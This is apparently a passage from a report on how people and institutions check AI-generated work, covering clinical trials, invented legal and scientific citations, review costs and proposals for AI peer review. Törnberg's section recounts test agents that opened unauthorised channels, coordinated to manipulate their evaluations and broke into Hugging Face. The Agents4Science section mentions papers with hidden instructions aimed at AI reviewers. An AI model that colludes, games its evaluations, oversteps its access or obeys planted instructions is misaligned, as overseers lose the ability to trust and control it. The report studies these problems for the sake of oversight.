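| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
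| CORA was wrong and the physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians almost always resisted bad advice when the citations looked irrelevant, but they gave up a correct answer about two times in three when a citation looked relevant. The second rate is based on only 23 decisions, so the true rate could be quite different. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, although the instructions said to keep the two judgements separate.

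By Chanda and colleagues' counts, the model, CORA, was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had the right answer before consulting it in 48 of these cases and kept that answer in 31, so they caught only about a third of CORA's errors.

### Whether a person and a model do better together

The same counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would therefore have scored higher by accepting every answer it gave than they did by using their judgement. A reviewer who always recognised whether the physician or CORA was right would have reached 94%, because the physicians knew some things that CORA got wrong, but they could not reliably tell when to trust themselves.

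In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and to fall short when the AI outperformed people. Most of those AI systems were much weaker than current ones, so AI now outperforms people more often.

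Later medical trials have mostly fitted the pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In one, physicians using GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer. In the other, from 2026, AI advice improved diagnosis whether physicians saw it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians working with the model did not clearly beat the model alone in either trial.

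Written cases favour the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant facts. A doctor on a ward has to notice that a patient is short of breath before she can describe it. The trials therefore apply more to a doctor who reviews a memo at her desk than to one who can go and see the patient.

### Where human review has worked

Pathologists resisted most of the bad advice in a trial of PulmoFoundation, a model that interprets slides of lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 readings (0.6%), and a pathologist had adopted a wrong suggestion in only 12 of those. Those 12 are a tenth of the model's errors, a far lower rate than in the mammogram experiment. The pathologists had the slides in front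 of them, and they had few bad suggestions to resist because the model was right almost 98% of the time.

Reviewers who have the original evidence can still be misled by an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue and estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of it. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they reversed their own judgement 67 times to agree with the AI, and more of these reversals were wrong (38) than right (29). Experts under time pressure did not give in more often, but their errors were larger when they did. Estimating a proportion by eye is difficult, and an expert who is unsure of her own estimate has little basis for rejecting the AI's.

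Doctors also seem to keep their independence when they can question and examine the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. It found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who used the chatbot and those who worked without it, whether on history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments, since copying should have made their notes different. The trial does not show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

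None of these trials isolates what makes review succeed, but together they suggest that it works best when a specialist can inspect the evidence directly, has a firm opinion of her own and is checking a model that is seldom wrong. The hospital's memo meets few of these conditions, because its evidence is spread over many papers and few readers will know them all.

### Invented citations in court

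Courts are a good place to see whether people review AI answers in practice, because lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file and a false citation is easy to expose. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

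The number of new cases may have peaked. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The recent figures may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, so lawyers may not have become more careful. He does not consider the total very high.

Many of these cases involved no professional, so they are not failures of professional review. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. But the number involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The database can't show how often lawyers fail to check, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were sound. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*,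 also warns that it leaves out other false citations, including those that no court noticed.

Some lawyers have asked AI to do the checking too. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who found cases through an internet search and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. The judge eventually ruled against his client by default.

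Judges can miss these errors too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted a law and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool to draft the order. In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

Searching court records for each citation would have prevented much of this. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that anyone can do this with free tools. Somebody has to do the search, but finding out that a case does not exist takes little legal skill.

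### Invented references in scientific papers

Peer reviewers have more expertise than most litigants, but they also miss invented references. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), it found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, only about 1% of the total. Three to five reviewers had reviewed each of those papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found almost 300 papers with invented citations at three conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

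Journals remove few invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real publications. Some real references fail to match because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the increase in unmatched references since language models came into wide use. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Moderators at one preprint server let through 79% of the invented references they received. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published journal versions, which kept 85% of the references the team took to be invented.

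A team at Columbia University arrived at much smaller numbers. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that the team checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 science and engineering papers and classified 1,135 as fabricated. The team checked only references with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. Many invented references probably lack one, so the count is likely to be far too low. Like the other team, the Columbia team found a steep rise, with the share of papers affected going from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. Only two of the 619 papers it identified had been retracted by the time of the audit.

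Reviewers miss invented references mainly because most of them never check. A paper may cite 50 works, and reviewers concentrate on its argument. People can check references well when they have help. Before publishing its 2026 proceedings, ACL, one of the main conferences on language processing, ran an automated check on accepted papers. Senior organisers then examined every reference that the program had flagged. They confirmed nonexistent references in more than 100 papers and withdrew their acceptance. The organisers didn't have to read thousands of sound references, because the program had already filtered them out. Their review also kept authors from losing a paper because a real reference was missing from a database.

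Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has hired GPTZero to check references during peer review. Such programs detect faulty references, but checking whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for usually takes much longer.

### The cost of checking

To test HalluHard's automatic judge against human verdicts, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students separately check ten answers to research questions, which contained a little over 120 claims. The work took "around 10 hours for both annotators", which is about two and a half minutes per claim for each student if the ten hours were shared, or about five if each spent ten hours. They spent much of that time understanding the cited papers. Even with this effort, the students agreed only about 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

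At that pace, an answer with a dozen claims takes 30 to 60 minutes to check. If a model writes it in one minute, one user can keep dozens of reviewers busy. The hospital's 40-claim memo would take one reader 100 to 200 minutes, and 20 such memos a week would take 33 to 67 hours, up to two people's full-time work.

Better models make each error more expensive to find. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each claim and never misses a fault.

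| Share of claims that are faulty | Average time to find one fault |
|---|---|
| 30% | 17 minutes |
| 3% | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 0.5% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

In the bottom row, the reviewer works for two days before finding anything. A real person would probably start to skim long before then, and the model's good record would seem to justify skimming. But the fault she misses may be just as dangerous as one in a bad memo.

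Reviewers can save time by checking only the claims that matter most. If programs have already looked up the references and redone the calculations, a doctor could check just the eight claims in the memo that would most affect treatment, which would take 20 to 40 minutes. But she might choose the wrong eight. She might well leave out the claim about patients over 80 because it sounds routine.

### When the reviewer is the weaker judge

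More time helps only if the reviewer can recognise the right answer. Experts in theoretical physics can no longer assume they can. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of about $2.30.

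Astra's score at first appeared lower. The researchers had marked several other answers wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in those solutions, and in every case the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. If they had treated the experts' solutions as final, they would have recorded the experts' errors as Astra's. They would have missed any mistake that Astra and an expert had both made, because matching answers counted as correct.

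Suppose that on such problems the model is right 98% of the time and the expert 90%, that their errors are independent, and that they never make the same mistake. They will disagree on 11.8% of problems. When they do, the probability that the model is right is

(0.98 × 0.10) / (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10) ≈ 83%

A reviewer who always overruled the model would reduce the accuracy of the final answers from 98% to 90%, and one who always deferred to it would add nothing. The sensible course is to treat each disagreement as a sign of a mistake and check both calculations, as the physicists did. The expert's work is then valuable as an independent second attempt, which is a good reason to finish it before looking at the model's answer.

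People can also check whether the model has answered the right question. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a published paper instead of the data specified in the question. Two weaker models used five-dimensional formulas on a four-dimensional problem. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. A person may be able to notice this kind of mistake even if they can't do the calculation faster or better than the model.

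Somebody has to decide which problem is worth solving before any calculation begins. Chandra and colleagues have found that when a problem proves too hard, AI agents are poor at switching to a simpler one that is just as interesting. When asked to suggest problems, the agents tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers acknowledge that these are impressions from experience, and the findings may not hold for later models.

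Maintaining the supply of capable reviewers will also take effort. Until recently, some of the 50 problems would have made good first projects for young physicists, who could have learned the methods and obtained an original result. Chandra and colleagues think such problems are now suitable only as exercises. If fewer students work through them, fewer will later be able to find a subtle mistake in a solution, whether a person or a model wrote it. This is an example of Hila's worry that a checking institution could run out of checkers.

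The same reversal occurs on a smaller scale at the hospital. A doctor should not overrule a program that calculates 290 patients per arm because she remembers respectable trials with 150. She is in a much better position to judge whether a fall in readmissions from 30% to 20% is plausible for her patients, and whether staying out of hospital is what matters most to them.

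## Designing rules for who checks AI work, and who answers for it

The hospital now has ways to catch most of the memo's faults. A program can look up the references and recompute the size of the trial, an AI reviewer can compare the memo with the papers it cites, and a doctor can judge what remains. But the invented paper still gets through if the doctor assumes a technician has run the program and the technician assumes the doctor checks references herself.

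An institution sets lasting rules for who does what when AI work is checked. The rules usually put the quickest checks first, so that nobody spends two hours reading a memo that a program could have rejected in a second. Checkers must record what they examined, so that later readers can tell which claims passed and which nobody checked. The rules also set out who benefits from careful work, who is held responsible for an error, and where an author can appeal when a checker rejects a sound claim.

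### Certifying AI systems as truthful

Evans and colleagues proposed institutions of this kind in *Truthful AI* (2021). Social norms and laws against fraud, perjury and defamation discourage people from lying, but an AI system has no career or savings to lose. The paper therefore proposed an explicit standard for AI systems, that they avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Nobody would have to prove that the system meant to deceive. The memo's citation of an invented paper would clearly qualify, since a one-minute catalogue search would have found no such paper.

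Certifiers would test a system before its release, which can prevent harm, but they would see only its answers to their own test questions. Adjudicators would rule on particular statements after release. They would see the errors that matter in practice, but only after someone had relied on them. Whoever deployed the system would face any penalties.

Some ways of checking AI work and holding people responsible for it now exist. Firms such as Artificial Analysis measure how often models give wrong answers instead of declining to answer, and courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented. But no institution seems to certify general-purpose models as truthful or to rule on their individual statements.

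The Alignment Forum comment *Truthfulness standards and credibility* objects that a certifier cannot observe truth directly. It can only require statements that it judges credible through its own process, and the easiest way to meet that standard may be to become more convincing. For instance, a model might learn to cite long papers that assessors rarely open. This objection is strong when a pass depends on an assessor's impression, but much weaker when a program recomputes a sample size, because persuasive writing does not change the result.

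### Seven principles for institutions of AI agents

Törnberg's more recent proposals concern populations of AI agents. He begins with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation system. Törnberg concludes that making each agent well behaved is not enough, because the rules under which agents interact also shape what they do together. The incident also suggests that agents assigned to check other agents might cooperate with them instead.

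He draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science done by AI agents.

| Principle | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Anyone who submits papers must also supply reviews |
| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only while they perform well, and authors can appeal to someone independent |
| Separate functions | Whether a claim is sound is one decision, and how much attention it deserves is another |
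| Independence | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's |
| Criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, and replications and successful challenges earn rewards |
| Human direction | People set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| Adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them |

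Agents can write papers far faster than volunteers can review them, so Törnberg suggests a reciprocal system of credits. Operators, the people or organisations that run the agents, earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator who submits 1,000 papers owes 3,000 reviews, so the supply of reviews grows with demand.

The obvious weakness is that an agent could produce 3,000 superficial reviews overnight. Törnberg expects this, along with collusion and barriers to newcomers, and suggests reviewing the reviews. That adds work, and the second round of reviews could be superficial too. Planting errors might take less work. An editor could add a few papers with deliberate errors to the queue and give credit only to operators whose agents find a reasonable share of them. Even if agents then looked only for the kinds of error that editors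 tend to plant, that would be better than not looking for any.

Törnberg wants a record of which model produced each review, so editors can judge whether the reviews are independent. If five reviewers agree but all run on the same model, an editor can discount their agreement. Corrections would rely on a record that lists a claim's current standing separately from its publication in a journal. When a study fails, the record would also list later work that relies on it. The hospital would then learn of problems with a trial behind its memo without having to search for a retraction.

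Törnberg presents all seven principles as hypotheses, because agents may not respond to incentives as people do. To test them, he proposes giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. For example, reviewing might be voluntary in one population and earn credits in the other. Researchers could give both populations the same manuscripts with known errors and count how many errors each corrected. They would separately measure whether the agents kept to their assigned goals, since a population could become more productive while following those goals less closely. Researchers can't run two copies of human science to make the same comparison. However, the results might not hold for the next generation of models, which could respond differently to the same rules.

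Törnberg also designed and runs MoltJournal, a not-for-profit journal that takes submissions from autonomous research agents through an interface made for programs. It applies five of the principles, leaving out human direction and adaptation. Long-term operators bear responsibility, the rules are machine-readable, and a public log records each decision. Törnberg offers the journal as an illustration and reports no results from it, so it is not yet evidence that the principles work.

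### AI systems as authors and reviewers

Evidence comes from simpler experiments such as Agents4Science, an online conference that Bianchi, Queen and colleagues organised in October 2025 and describe in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). An AI model had to be the main author of each paper, with people as co-authors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

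The three models scored submissions very differently despite identical instructions. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23, so the average submission would have passed on Gemini's score alone and fallen far short on GPT-5's. On the papers that a human also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the human's by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results.

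A much simpler program was also useful. It searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one as possibly invented in 56% of the submissions, though some flagged references may have been real works that the search missed. Another program found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and neither was accepted. Papers whose authors said AI had produced them almost entirely made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances, which suggests that human involvement helped.

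Agents4Science gave authors no chance to revise. *aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where AI reviewers criticise a paper, its AI author revises it, and five models then vote on whether to publish it. A paper needs three votes to be published. The researchers tried this with ten AI-written papers.

| Model | Original papers accepted | Revised papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
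| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 7 |

The number of accepted papers rose from one to seven after revision, and the acceptance rate for a larger set of research proposals rose from 0% to 45.2%. But Claude rejected every revised paper and DeepSeek accepted every one, so their votes cancelled out and the other three models decided the outcome. A different choice of models could have produced a very different result. Zhang and colleagues did not have human experts judge whether the papers had improved. In a separate comparison, AI judges preferred the revised papers 90–95% of the time, and 100% of the time when a letter replying to the reviewers was included. The letter did not change the papers themselves, though the rate was already too high to rise much.

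Human specialists can be harsher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two specialists rejected both papers that AI agents had written, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly motivated experiments, a lack of new ideas and impenetrable prose. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that a conference on artificial life accepted a paper after outside review. The paper's human authors had used AI for parts of the research, then verified and edited the manuscript thoroughly, and they remain responsible for its claims. These are only three papers, but they fit the pattern at Agents4Science. Some newer platforms also allow human criticism. *AiraXiv* (2026), for example, lets readers discuss each paper alongside its AI reviews.

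### When claims outrun the checkers

The main conference track at NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to Zong and Zhang. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a mathematical account of what happens when this kind of growth continues and the capacity to check does not keep up. They define

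pressure = (number of claims × cost of a decisive check) / checking capacity

Suppose that a conference receives 1,000 papers with one main claim each, that a decisive check takes five hours, and that reviewers have 2,500 hours in total. The pressure is 2, so they can check half the claims. In general the share they can check, q, is 1 divided by the pressure, or 100% if the pressure is below 1. Reviewers judge the other papers by signs such as polished writing or a small gain on a benchmark. The correlation between a paper's score and its real merit is then

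1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

where r compares the size of the errors in those superficial judgements with the real differences between papers (strictly, it is the ratio of their variances). As a field matures and improvements get smaller, r rises, because real differences become harder to see.

| Papers | Hours per check | r | Share checked | Correlation of score with merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.67 |
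| 5,000 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 100 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 0.67 |

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual conference. The formula treats every score as a blend of checked and unchecked judgement. If reviewers check some papers fully and others not at all, (1 − q) should not be squared and 0.67 becomes 0.53, but the correlation still falls as pressure rises.

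In You et al.'s model, authors divide their effort between careful work and polish. Careful work is rewarded whether or not anyone checks the paper, but each further hour of it adds less. Polish is rewarded only if nobody checks. Suppose the first hour of careful work earns 6 points, and an hour of polish earns 10 points on an unchecked paper. If reviewers check half the papers, an hour of polish earns 5 points on average, so some careful work is worthwhile. If they check a tenth, it earns 9, and an author who wants only points will do no careful work. The main result is a proof that this happens whenever the average return on polish is at least as high as the return on the first bit of careful work. A conference's past reputation doesn't prevent this, because it dates from when the pressure was lower.

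You et al. go too far in calling this outcome inevitable if capacity stays fixed while claims multiply. Many scientists care whether their results are true, and many fear being exposed years later, but the model includes neither motive. You et al. also acknowledge that a field could prove them wrong by keeping its scores closely tied to merit under high pressure. Still, the model is useful for understanding why the purpose of an AI reviewer matters. An AI reviewer trained to predict human reviewers' scores produces more scores without any more checking. You et al. instead recommend using AI to make decisive checks easier to run (last row of the table). For example, an AI system could rerun a paper's code with different random seeds or match each claim to its evidence.

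You et al. also want conferences to audit a random sample of accepted papers. If auditors examined 5% of papers and caught every exaggerated result in them, exaggerating would still be worthwhile on average unless the harm from being caught were at least 19 times the gain from getting away with it. The findings would be published as corrections rather than punishments, so the deterrent would have to come mostly from embarrassment, which may be enough for a scientist with a career to protect.

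### Deciding what to check

Even when checking takes less effort, people cannot look at everything closely. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes checkpoints at which an agent stops work until a person has reviewed it. A checkpoint might come when the agent moves from exploring ideas to testing one, when its confidence drops, when it has used a set amount of computing time or when its results look odd. Routine results would get only automated checks, and high-stakes claims would get a full human review. For results in between, a person would inspect a random sample and anything a program had flagged. Agents with a good record in a field would face lighter checks there.

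Zong and Zhang's "community verification layer", proposed in October 2026, would instead collect the checks that researchers already do when they teach a paper or reuse its code, most of which now stay in private notes. Each contribution would state which claim and which version of the paper it covers, and how thorough the check was. The proposal has eight levels, from a note on a paper's relevance, through checking a single citation and running the code, to independent replication and successful use. Many notes of interest in a paper could therefore not outweigh one reader's discovery of a flaw in its proof.

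| | Mo's checkpoints | Zong and Zhang's community layer |
|---|---|---|
| When checking happens | During the research | For as long as people use the work |
| What sets the depth | The stakes, the agent's record and warning signs | Uncertainty, importance, neglect and cost |
| What the record holds | An automatic log of the agent's actions | Evaluations of particular claims |
| Main risk | Delays, and costs that small laboratories cannot afford | A flood of trivial papers and shallow notes |

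Zong and Zhang would also direct people to the most valuable checks. They suggest a priority score that multiplies the checker's competence and independence, the claim's uncertainty, importance and neglect, and the value of the extra evidence, then divides by the time or other resources the check needs. Suppose a geriatrician could either recompute the memo's trial size for a third time or search trial registers for results in patients over 80, and the two checks differ only in uncertainty, neglect and time. Recomputing scores 0.1 for uncertainty and 0.2 for neglect and takes one hour, while searching scores 0.8 and 1 and takes ten hours. The priorities are 0.02 and 0.08, so the search comes first.

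One drawback of multiplying is that a claim nobody is competent to check gets a priority of zero for everyone. The system would need a separate rule to flag such claims.

The two proposals would work well together, because a later checker could use Mo's logs to see what an agent had tried and discarded. Neither has been tested. Mo also doubts that AI can supply the missing capacity, since any AI checker would itself need checking, and argues that the chain must end in human judgement. But in some fields the chain can end in something else, such as a mathematical proof, which settled the question in Mo's own example of an opaque AI system that helped produce sound results.

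### Whether reviewers should see the AI's review first

Journals that use both human and AI reviewers have to choose which go first. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, suggest starting with an AI review designed for the journal. Submitting authors would reply to it or withdraw, and human reviewers would then receive the paper, the AI review and the reply. This would save human effort on routine checks and give authors a chance to contest the AI's mistakes.

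The danger is that all the human reviewers absorb the same mistake. Törnberg and Zong and Zhang therefore want reviewers to record a verdict before they see anyone else's. Bhargava and colleagues accept that the danger is real and include it in a model. If reviewers give the AI review a weight w, the typical size of the error in their combined judgement (its variance) is

w² × A + (1 − w)² × B

where A is the variance of the AI review's error and B that of the human panel's. More human reviewers reduce B but do nothing about the first term. In one of their examples, three people working without AI have an error of 0.476. Two people who share the same total time and give the AI review a weight of 20% have an error of 0.463, even though the AI review alone is less accurate than a single human reviewer. The advantage depends on restraint, however. With the same numbers, a weight of 40% raises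 the error to about 0.54, worse than three people without AI.

Some dermatologists gave up correct answers when an AI system's citations looked relevant, which suggests that such restraint is hard. A sensible compromise would be for each reviewer to write a short verdict before reading the AI review and the authors' reply, and then revise it. This would lose some of the time that the AI review saves, and it would not stop reviewers from privately consulting chatbots beforehand, as some already do. Bhargava and colleagues argue that an official AI review at least lets a journal measure how strongly the review influences people.

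### Solving and understanding in mathematics

AI systems can now solve famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and proof checkers can often confirm the answers. Correctness is therefore becoming easier to check, but an answer can be correct without anyone understanding it.

For a long time, solving a famous problem was a good sign of understanding, because the person who solved it had nearly always understood something new about it. But a machine-checked proof with millions of lines can show that an answer is true without helping anyone see why.

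Such a proof still has value, because people can use the theorem now and study the proof later. But a field that rewards only solutions gives nobody a reason to study the proof. Zong and Zhang's scheme would help because it records separately whether readers understand a paper, whether its claims hold up and whether it is useful, while proof checkers can show only that the claims hold up.

A conference could test authors' understanding by requiring a video in which one of them explains the paper. The video would take time and be hard to delegate, although AI could write the script. The conference could also make every submission public under its authors' names. Authors would then risk more by submitting a weak paper than they do when submissions are confidential and only the committee sees them. A limit on submissions per author would also reduce reviewers' workload, but only if the number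 of authors did not grow.

### Who pays for an error

All of these incentives work on people. An audit will not make a model more careful, because the model has no reputation to lose. A developer can retrain a faulty model, but this repairs the model without deterring it.

The usual proposal is to hold a person or organisation responsible. Mo would have each paper name the human who verified each AI contribution. Törnberg's journal holds operators responsible under a persistent identity, so they cannot escape a bad record by renaming an agent. Zong and Zhang would privately verify every contributor's identity but let people publish under a stable pseudonym, which protects junior researchers who criticise powerful ones.

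Whoever is named as responsible needs a realistic chance of finding the error. A doctor who must sign 20 memos a week, with five minutes for each, would take the blame without making the memos safer. Responsibility should fall at least partly on whoever can prevent the mistake. The doctor can fairly answer for a medical claim that she had time to examine. The hospital decides how much time she gets and whether a program checks the references first, so it should answer for an invented paper that no one looked up. If the developer advertised that its citations are always real, it shares the blame.

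People with something to gain can also take control of the checkers. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Truthful AI*, one commenter feared "Ministries of Truth" that would train AI systems to repeat a party line and then certify them as truthful. People would trust these systems more than uncertified ones, which would make the deception worse. A reply in the Alignment Forum's discussion of the paper is that standards could be optional and users could choose among competing evaluators.

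Competition among evaluators limits the damage any one of them can do if an interest group captures it, but makes it more likely that at least one is captured. If each of five evaluators independently has a 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 41%, while the chance that all five are is 1 in 100,000. Competition also lets people choose an evaluator that shares their opinions and lets companies choose a lenient one.

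Public records and independent appeals offer more protection, especially when outsiders can repeat the check. If a captured body approved 150 patients per arm, it would soon be exposed, because anyone with the formula can calculate that the correct number is 290. It could approve the claim about patients over 80 with much less risk of being caught, since exposing that mistake might take a new trial.
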